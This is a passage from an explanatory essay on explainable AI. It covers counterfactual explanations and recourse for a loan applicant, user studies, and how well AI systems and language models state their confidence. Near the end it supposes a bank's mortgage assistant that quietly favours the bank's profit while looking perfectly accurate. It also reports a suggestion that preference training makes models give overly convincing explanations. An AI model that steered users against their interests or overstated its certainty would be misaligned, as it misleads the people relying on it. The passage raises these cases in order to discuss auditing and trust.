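Clara, another invented person, applies for a loan, and the bank's program refuses her. As the affected person, she probably wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Researchers call "why this rather than that?" a contrastive question, and the answer depends on which alternative she has in mind. If Clara asks why the bank refused her when it approved a colleague on the same salary, the answer may be that he has less debt. If she asks why it didn't offer her a smaller loan, the answer may be that the bank doesn't offer smaller loans. She doesn't need an account of the whole model in either case.

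A counterfactual explanation answers the question "Why this output instead of that one?" by giving an input that would have produced the other output. It describes how the model behaves, which is not necessarily how the world works.

### The nearest approved application

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people affected by automated decisions what would have led to a different result. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that she would have got it on £45,000. They wanted these statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn how to get a different one next time, without the lender having to disclose how its model works.

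A computer finds the counterfactual by searching for the input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual input and x′ is the altered one.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, and y′ is the output the person wants. Squaring the gap penalises inputs that miss the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, which penalises large changes.
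- λ sets how much missing the target matters compared with staying close. The search starts with a low value and raises it until the output is near enough to the target.

Training a model holds the data fixed and adjusts the model. This search holds the model fixed and adjusts one person's data.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 4, with both amounts in units of €10,000. Clara has an income of 4 and a debt of 2, so she scores 8 − 6 = 2. She could reach 4 by raising her income to 5 or by cutting her debt to about 1.33. A search for the smallest total change will cut her debt, because that takes a change of 0.67 instead of 1. If λ, the weight on reaching the target score, is 1, the search stops at a debt of 1.39 and a score of 3.83, which is still a refusal. With λ at 100, the score is 3.998, which is also just short, so a developer would set the target slightly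 above 4.

Other distance measures give Clara different answers.

| Distance measure | Nearest approved application | What Clara would change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Income 4, debt 1.33 | €6,700 less debt |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by a typical spread (here 2 for income, 1 for debt) | Income 5, debt 2 | €10,000 more income |
| Straight-line distance | Income 4.31, debt 1.54 | €3,100 more income and €4,600 less debt |

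Wachter and colleagues suggest the measure in the middle row as a starting point. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which for income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. A change then counts as small if the feature varies a lot among people in the data. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read. In Clara's case, extra income is the nearest change whenever incomes are more than 1.5 times as spread out as debts, regardless of how hard either change would be for her.

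Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but when the search used straight-line distance, it produced values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0. Once they restricted race to 0 or 1 and used their preferred distance measure, they found that one Black student's predicted grade would have been average if she had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. She couldn't act on this result, but it would be evidence that the model had used her race.

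### From a changed input to an action

Clara finds a second job that raises her income by exactly €10,000, but she needs a car to get there and borrows €3,000 to buy one. Her income is now 5 and her debt is 2.3, so she scores 10 − 6.9 = 3.1, and the bank refuses her again. With the car loan, she would have needed €14,500 of extra income.

The counterfactual was correct for an application with more income and the same debt, but Clara couldn't produce that application by taking this job. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses a lender that considers both income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets his length of employment and may still be rejected. If he stays and waits for a raise, both figures improve, so he needs a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.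 An applicant who is told only that his income is too low can't tell that changing jobs could count against him.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use causal models to find recourse, which means actions that could get an affected person a different decision. They treat each action as an intervention that can also alter other features. In their example, a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. If only one feature changes, he needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

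Now suppose that people in his position save 30% of their salary. The calculation follows the same three steps as the individual what-if questions in medicine:

1. Work out what is particular to him. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so his balance is $2,500 above what his salary alone would predict.
2. Change his salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate his balance, which becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

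His total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, not $25,000.

Karimi and colleagues prove that a change copied from a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person alters don't affect any others. They also distinguish features a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that can't change. A method that rules out everything a person can't alter directly would wrongly treat the credit score as fixed.

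An experiment compared the nearest counterfactual with the causal method on 50 people whom a model trained on German credit data had rated as risky. Following the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average than following the causal method with one type of model, and 65% more with another. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less.

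These difficulty scores come from a formula that divides each change by the range of that feature in the data, and nobody asked the applicants how hard the changes would be. By this formula, getting the $10,000 raise in the salary example is about half as hard as saving an extra $5,000, and many people would disagree. The causal method also requires knowing how features affect one another. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that no method can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a later method that makes success likely when researchers know only which features affect which. But causal information is rarely available in real settings, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022).

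### A better score or a better outcome

Suppose Clara borrows €7,000 from her sister and uses it to pay off part of her bank debt. If the sister's loan doesn't appear in the bank's records, her recorded debt falls to 1.3 and her score rises to 4.1. The bank approves her, although she owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. Karimi and colleagues give borrowing from family as a way to raise a bank balance. Their framework counts Clara's loan as successful recourse, because the aim is to change the model's output.

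Barocas and colleagues describe such "gaming" as one case of a wider gap between features and actions, since there are often several ways to change a feature and the lender has only some of them in mind. Gaming can also hurt the applicant, if she ends up with a loan she can't repay. In medicine the gap is more dangerous. It could be true that PREDICT, the heart-risk calculator, would give a patient a lower score if she weren't taking blood pressure tablets, but telling her to stop taking them would be terrible advice.

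As in Anna's case, only an estimate of cause and effect would show whether a change improves the real outcome. Barocas and colleagues conclude that lenders can prevent gaming only by building models from features that help cause repayment or default. This would probably make some models less accurate, because a feature can predict well without being a cause.

### Which counterfactual, and for how long?

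Clara's two options, more income or less debt, are equally valid, and there may be hundreds of options when a model has dozens of features. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the sufficient kind. An income of 5 would be enough to get Clara approved, but it isn't necessary, since she could reduce her debt instead.

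People don't reliably prefer the nearest counterfactual. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), users preferred the nearest one in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people in credit scenarios over two days and built a model of how users choose, which predicted their preferred option with 84.37% accuracy. Both samples are too small to support firm conclusions about loan applicants in general.

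Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals so that the person can choose. The bank may resist because each counterfactual reveals part of its model. If Clara learns that an income of 5 with a debt of 2 is just enough, and so is an income of 4 with a debt of 1.33, she can draw a line through the two points and recover the bank's entire rule. Recovering a complicated model would take many more counterfactuals, but Barocas and colleagues expect the same tension with long lists of counterfactuals and with tools that let applicants try out changes themselves.

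Some counterfactuals describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The usual remedy is to search only near real people in the data. According to *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024), a counterfactual found this way shows at most that somebody could have those values, but recourse requires that the person receiving the explanation can reach them. The method may also give ethnic minorities worse explanations if the model includes ethnicity and most of the data come from the majority.

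A counterfactual can also become outdated. Suppose Clara takes a year to raise her income to 5, and meanwhile the bank raises the required score from 4 to 4.5. The bank still refuses her, even though she made the change described in the explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites earlier findings that counterfactuals can become invalid when the data change, and that counterfactuals from one model may not work for another equally accurate model.

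One remedy is to build in a margin. With an income of 5.25, Clara would still have been approved after the bank's change, though she would have had to earn another €2,500, which might not have been necessary. Some methods produce a range for each feature, and any combination of values within those ranges gets the desired output. For Clara, that could be an income of 5.2 to 5.6 with a debt of 1.8 to 2.1, since even the worst combination scores 4.1. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues favour a legal remedy, under which the bank would have to treat the explanation as a promise and approve anyone who makes the stated changes. That protects the applicant, but the bank would have to lend to some people whom its newer model rates as bad risks.

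People may also make only part of the recommended change, which *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examines. If Clara's income rises to 4.6, her score is 3.2, and she needs only another €4,000. Under other models, a partial change could leave her worse off. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender whose model favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who aims for four years but applies a little late has passed the favoured range.

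### Choices the lender makes

The bank chooses the distance measure, and two banks with different customers can get different answers from the same method. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender's data make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to wait a year or get a raise.

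The bank also decides what counts as a favourable outcome. Loans come with different interest rates, so an explanation of how to get "a loan" may describe how to get an expensive one. An applicant who would accept only a low rate learns nothing useful from it and may not realise that better terms exist. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most profit.

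If the bank sets the search to leave race unchanged, no counterfactual will mention race, even if the model relies on it heavily. Clara might then believe that the bank refused her only because of things she could control. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual that omits a protected characteristic is no evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant, and consider statistical analysis of many decisions a better way to find bias. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* argues that the methods for generating counterfactuals can be manipulated too, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the explanations alone.

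Even a well-meaning bank lacks much of the information it needs to give good advice. It doesn't know whether Clara cares for a relative, plans to study, or needs to change jobs for better health insurance. It could ask her or collect the information elsewhere, but then she would give up privacy to get an explanation meant to increase her control over her life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They don't think the trade is always bad, since people tell their lawyers a great deal, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders generally have no such duty.

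### Do counterfactuals help people understand or decide?

Researchers have put far more effort into generating counterfactuals than into testing them. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites surveys covering more than 350 algorithms. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of the papers proposing such methods include any user evaluation.

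Röber and colleagues ran an online experiment with 236 people, who estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. Participants saw no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price €50,000 lower. Everyone completed three tasks:

- In 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction with any explanation and estimated the true price.
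- In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
- In the last 30, they chose between letting the AI estimate the price and doing it themselves.

In the first task, people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. Single counterfactuals gave a smaller improvement that wasn't significant (p = 0.08). In the second task, with the explanations no longer on the screen, people who had seen any of them weren't significantly better at estimating the price or predicting the AI's answer, which suggests they hadn't learned more about how the model behaved.

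In the third task, people who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they used the AI, so relying on it more was probably sensible here. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell whether people would have relied just as readily on a worse one. They claim that ranges are superior to the other explanations but found no significant differences between the explanation types, so the study supports ranges over no explanation but leaves open whether they are better than single values.

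Earlier results were also mixed. Röber and colleagues list several studies in which single counterfactuals improved people's measured understanding and others in which they did not, though people fairly consistently reported finding the counterfactuals useful.

Whether counterfactuals reduce over-reliance seems to depend a good deal on who is using them and for what. Upadhyay and colleagues describe two studies. In one, by Lee and Chew, clinical experts and lay people assessed a physical condition, and both groups followed wrong AI assessments less often with counterfactuals than with explanations based on features. In the other, judges assessing defendants before trial misread the counterfactuals at first and eventually ignored them.

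### Do they help people get a different decision?

In those experiments, people judged a case with an AI's help. Upadhyay and colleagues instead tested whether counterfactuals do what they are meant to do for someone like Clara. Online participants acted as careers advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars for each of four skills, and each course would add one star. Participants could pick up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and earned more if the student succeeded sooner. They knew that the students were short of money and had to reapply quickly, but the algorithm did not have this information.

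Some participants received a counterfactual with their tasks, and others received reason codes, which list the features that counted most in the decision. In half of the conditions, following the explanation directly took two semesters. In the others it took three, although a two-semester plan existed.

Counterfactuals and reason codes led to similar rates of acceptance. When the timetable conflicted with the explanation, people shown counterfactuals chose slower plans than people shown reason codes. Most participants with counterfactuals focused on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often considered speed as well. In a later experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues showed participants two counterfactuals instead of one. More applications succeeded than with reason codes, but the plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the explanation.

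Participants nevertheless liked reason codes least in every experiment, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings. One such study is *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), in which 206 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The internship task was artificial, and the researchers designed the conflicting timetables to expose this weakness, so the results show that it can occur but not how common it is. But few lenders or employers know everything that affects an applicant's plans.

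### Naming the action

A directive explanation names something the person could do. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of an explanation. The first gave only the counterfactual, such as a required income above $42,000. The second added a general action, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific one, such as paying off a car loan. Fifty-four online participants, acting as loan officers, ranked the three versions in each of 15 scenarios. They put the specific action first in about 50% of the rankings, the general action in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 24%.

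Half of the rankings therefore favoured something other than a specific instruction. Participants' choices varied with the scenario, social considerations and whether the action seemed feasible. They were choosing what to tell a customer, so the study doesn't show what refused applicants would prefer, or whether any of them would get a loan sooner.

Singh and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, but they also outline how a program could generate them. It would treat the search for recourse as a planning problem, giving each action a probability of success and a measure of how burdensome it is. Asking for a raise might take Clara little effort but succeed only 30% of the time, while taking a second job would be nearly certain to succeed but take up her evenings. The program would then look for the sequence of actions that best balances the chance of success against the burden. This would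 deal with the car loan if somebody had entered it into the program.

### Mistaking the model for the world

People may take a counterfactual about a model as a fact about cause and effect. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this by asking 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on raising his salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

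Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Those who saw counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings across the factors than either of the other groups. Knowing only the AI's prediction made no significant difference.

Participants also rated how well each factor predicts salary. Both AI groups gave higher ratings than the control group but didn't differ significantly from each other. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary, without changing how well they thought the factors predict it. The two can differ, since a penthouse may well be a sign of a high salary even though renting one won't raise anyone's salary.

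In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn found that pointing out that AI systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. A bank could add such a warning, but Clara would then have to reconcile being told that a higher income would get her the loan with being told that the program's use of income doesn't prove that earning more would make her more likely to repay it.

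## How far should the user trust a particular answer?

Suppose a program that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs gets 90% of 1,000 test images right. It correctly diagnoses 855 of the 900 common lesions (95%) but only 45 of the 100 rare ones. A doctor examining a rare lesion may have read that the program is 90% accurate, but the chance that it is right this time is 45%.

The program's overall accuracy can help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but a doctor deciding whether to follow its answer for one patient needs evidence about that patient's case. One source of evidence is the program's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer being right.

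The program's record on similar cases also helps the user judge how far to trust an answer. The program could find the 50 past cases most like this one and show how many it got right. If it got 40 right, the best estimate of its accuracy here is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Using 200 cases would halve that margin, but some of the added cases would be less like her patient. The result also depends on how the developers measure similarity, just as Clara's nearest approved application depended on how the bank measured distance.

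The system should also tell the doctor when a case is unlike its training data, because it can still give such a case a confident diagnosis. A program that divides 100% among seven skin diagnoses will do the same with a photograph of a tattoo, and may put most of it on one diagnosis. A separate check can measure how far a new image is from the training images, and warn the doctor if it is farther away than 99% of ordinary images. One ordinary image in 100 will trigger a false warning. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about ten of every eleven warnings will be false, and doctors may learn to ignore them.

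### Two systems that are right equally often

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) recommends that systems tell users when a prediction is uncertain. But even an accurate statement of uncertainty may not help users decide.

In an invented example, two systems answer the same 100 cases, and each gets 70 right. System A displays 70% confidence every time. System B displays 90% confidence on 60 cases, and gets 54 of them right. It displays 40% on the other 40, and gets 16 right. A user deciding alone would have a 60% chance of being right on each case.

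| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every case alone | 60 right | 60 right |
| User always follows the system | 70 right | 70 right |
| User follows it only when its confidence is above 60% | 70 right | 54 + 24 = 78 right |

Both systems are calibrated, since their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Only B has metacognitive sensitivity, because its confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The user can do no better than follow every answer from A, but she can follow B's 60 confident answers and decide the other 40 herself.

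Researchers often measure sensitivity by AUC. In the radiotherapy example, AUC compared survivors with patients who died. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and B scores 0.79.

Calibration is easier to repair than sensitivity. Suppose System C gives the same answers as B but displays 99% where B displays 90%, and 80% where B displays 40%. A user who believed those numbers would follow C every time and get 70 right. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of cases, is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 40 = 21.4 percentage points. The developers could remove this error by relabelling 99% as 90% and 80% as 40%. Relabelling could not make A more sensitive, because A gives the same number for its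 right and wrong answers.

The user doesn't need to know her own accuracy exactly. Any estimate between 40% and 90% will lead her to the same choices with B. But if she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will never follow B and will get only 60 right.

The example does assume that the cases B finds hard are no harder for her. If she were right on only 40% of those, deciding them alone would gain nothing, and the total would stay at 70. In general:

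Joint accuracy = share of cases she decides × her accuracy on them + share she leaves to the system × its accuracy on them

The comparison is the same as when a system hands cases to a specialist, except that here the user chooses which cases to keep.

### An experiment with coloured dots

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people benefit from sensitivity in practice. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and picked the most common colour. One colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials.

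Each participant worked with one of five AI assistants. Four were right 66% of the time but differed in sensitivity, and the fifth was less accurate but highly sensitive. Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for the accuracy of a person who makes ideal use of the AI's confidence. The last column shows the formula's result for each group, assuming people were equally accurate on every trial.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity (AUC) | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use of the advice |
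|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four assistants that were right 66% of the time, greater sensitivity led to significantly better decisions. More participants also outperformed both the AI and their own unaided answers, and the average margin over the better of the two grew. The assistant that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three of these four, those with sensitivities of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. A hospital that chose between systems on accuracy alone could therefore pick the less useful one.

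The gains were small at the levels of sensitivity that real systems often reach. Raising sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two percentage points, and most of the improvement came above 0.76. The task also suited this kind of advice. Every animation had the same mix of colours, so the cases where the AI was uncertain were probably no harder for people than the rest. Participants could also learn what the AI's confidence meant from 100 rounds of immediate feedback, whereas a doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

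Without that practice, people interpret percentages in very different ways, as Lim and Dey's participants did. Li and Steyvers cite several studies in which better calibration improved joint performance, and one that found exceptions. A display could help by stating how often the system has been right at a given confidence level, for example in 54 of the last 60 cases in which it gave 90%.

### Shortlists with a guarantee

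A system can also express uncertainty by giving a shortlist of answers that gets longer when the system is less certain. Conformal prediction is a method of drawing up such lists so that they include the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the developers of a skin-lesion program want a rate of 90%. In a simple version of the method, they take four steps:

1. They set aside 99 past cases with known diagnoses that they did not use to train the program.
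2. They give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the program gave the right answer a low probability.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

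With n cases and a target rate of 1 − α, the developers take the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The table shows the lists for four invented patients.

| Patient | Harmless mole | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 3% | 5% | Mole |
| 2 | 55% | 40% | 5% | Mole, melanoma |
| 3 | 48% | 19% | 33% | All three |
| 4 | 80% | 12% | 8% | Mole |

The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. In 90 of those places, her score is no higher than the cutoff, so her list includes the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the program's probabilities are poor, although the lists will then be longer.

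The 90% is an average over cases and doesn't apply to each patient. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and 846 of them (94%) get a list that includes the right diagnosis. The other 100 have rare conditions, and only 54 of them do. The total is 900, which meets the promised 90%, but 46% of patients with rare conditions get a list without the right diagnosis. A list with one entry isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right either.

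The guarantee also holds only on average across the different sets of cases the developers might have set aside. With only 99 cases set aside, the actual rate at one hospital could easily be 87% or 93%. If the hospital's mix of patients later changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Developers can set a separate cutoff for each age group or clinic, but they then need enough past cases from each one.

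In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal lists, which are lists of possible answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate. In a randomised trial whose plan they published in advance, people who received conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people who received fixed-length lists with the same guaranteed rate. A conformal list is short for an easy case and long for a hard one, so users can judge from its length how hard the case is. This comparison doesn't show whether a list helps people more than a single answer with a well-calibrated percentage.

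*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a list is underdefined, and the biopsy decision shows why. Patient 4's 12% probability of melanoma is above the earlier example's 10% threshold for a biopsy, but his list contains only "mole". The lists for patients 2 and 3 include melanoma but don't show whether it is likely or barely made the cutoff. The developers chose the cutoff to control how often lists omit the right answer, regardless of how serious each omission would be. A doctor deciding on treatment would still need the probabilities.

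### How well language models state their confidence

Researchers commonly get a confidence figure from a language model either by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers as it produces text or by asking it for a percentage. Companies often don't give users access to the internal probabilities, so the percentage may be the only figure a user can get.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people.

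In one set, the models had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state how likely the prediction was to be within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. On average, the models gave their predictions a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. Across this set, five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for six chat models.

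The error depends on difficulty, so a user can't correct for it by subtracting nine points from every figure. That would make the easy answers look even less reliable than they are, and she would still trust the hard ones too much.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some questions asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better.

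Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A model that always stated 95% confidence and was right 60% of the time would score about 0.36, so a model can score that badly even when most of its answers are right. The only human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

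ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, since its score equals that of the supposed winner to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The contrast between the best and worst models is much clearer.

Newer models still differ widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. The table shows results for two of these models when they had only the relevant files. It leaves out six answers in which Fable 5's confidence was below 80%.

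| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100% | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89% | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for every answer, so those figures would have given a user little help in spotting the mistakes. A drop in Fable 5's confidence from the nineties to the eighties was a useful warning, although the lower figure was still too high. When the relevant files were mixed with many others, Fable 5 also became somewhat overconfident at the top of its range, averaging 93.5% confidence on answers that were right 88.9% of the time.

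These figures probably exaggerate overconfidence because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a number had a confidence of 80% or more, but this fell to about half under a provisional rescoring. The study is also small, and its only author works for a company.

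Sánchez argues that someone who has to sign off on an answer needs a link from each claim to a document they can open and check. The doctors and teachers in Mansi and colleagues' study similarly asked for cross-references to sources they trusted. Checking a source takes longer than reading a confidence percentage, but it can reveal an error even when the percentage is high.

### Withhold the answer or hedge it?

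A developer could try to prevent confident errors by having a model answer only when its confidence is high, but this would also withhold some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calculates how many. In its simulation, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time and has a sensitivity of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the developer would have to withhold 52% of the model's correct answers. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the developer would still have to withhold about 28%. The paper reports that language models' sensitivity on realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85, so System B, at 0.79, is fairly typical.

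Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give uncertain answers but to hedge them. They propose that the wording should match the model's internal uncertainty, so that "I am uncertain" means the model would probably give a conflicting answer if someone asked again. This standard doesn't require the answer to be true, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would meet it by stating that answer firmly. Asking the same question five times can reveal the model's uncertainty if the answers differ, but five identical answers don't prove that the answer is right.

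Their paper argues for a research goal and includes no test with users. A hedge also helps only if people read it as the developers intended and do not mistake other features of the text for signs of confidence.

### What users infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with users' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old.

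| Model | Sensitivity of the model's internal confidence | Sensitivity of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the ordinary explanations conveyed very little of this information to users. Users also generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because the researchers picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected a model's usual performance would have looked overconfident on such a set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

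In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them identify the right answers. Sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of confidence, too small a difference to show that either was better.

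Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, users' estimates were better calibrated and more sensitive. But the researchers selected the cases afterwards and chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to suit the data, so they simulated a better assistant without testing one.

Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it did not change the accuracy of their own answers on the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

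The same would happen with System B if its user were right only 35% of the time. Even B's least confident answers, which are right 40% of the time, would be right more often than she is, so she should follow all of them. Knowing that an answer is doubtful would still help her if she could look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision. Participants in the experiment could do none of these, so the study may understate how useful honest wording is in ordinary life.

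### Trust in ability and trust in aims

All of these measures concern how likely the system is to be right. A user also needs to know whether the system serves her interests, which no confidence score shows.

Suppose two mortgages would suit each of a bank's customers, and the bank's assistant always recommends the one that earns the bank a larger profit and costs the customer £300 a year more. If the bank's test counts any suitable mortgage as a right answer, the assistant is right every time. It could display a confidence of 100% and be perfectly calibrated, and customers who followed it would still pay more than they needed to. The fault is in what the bank counted as right, which the percentage doesn't show.

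Zhao and Xu write that users need to feel confident that an AI system fits their values and goals, and to understand how it makes decisions. Feeling confident isn't enough if the system doesn't actually fit them. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. An assistant that did this well would sometimes put another party's claim ahead of its user's, for instance by refusing to help her deceive a lender. So even a well-designed assistant should give its users some explanation of whose interests it considers and when.

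Training can also unintentionally give a system aims that differ from the user's. Developers often train language models on people's choices between answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why models produce overly convincing explanations, since people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Such explanations may leave users more certain than they should be.

Evidence about an assistant's aims has to come from something other than its record of right and wrong answers. An auditor could submit the same customer's details to the mortgage assistant twice, changing only which mortgage earns the bank more. If the recommendation changed too, the bank's profit must have influenced it. A customer who sees a single recommendation can't make that comparison, but she can ask which mortgages the assistant left out and what each would cost her and earn the bank.

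## Do explanations lead people to better decisions?

The reasons behind an answer might help a user judge whether it is right when a confidence figure doesn't. A doctor who sees that a program based its diagnosis on a shadow at the edge of an X-ray can look at the shadow and judge for herself. Researchers have tested this idea in many experiments, most of which found little benefit.

### The pooled results

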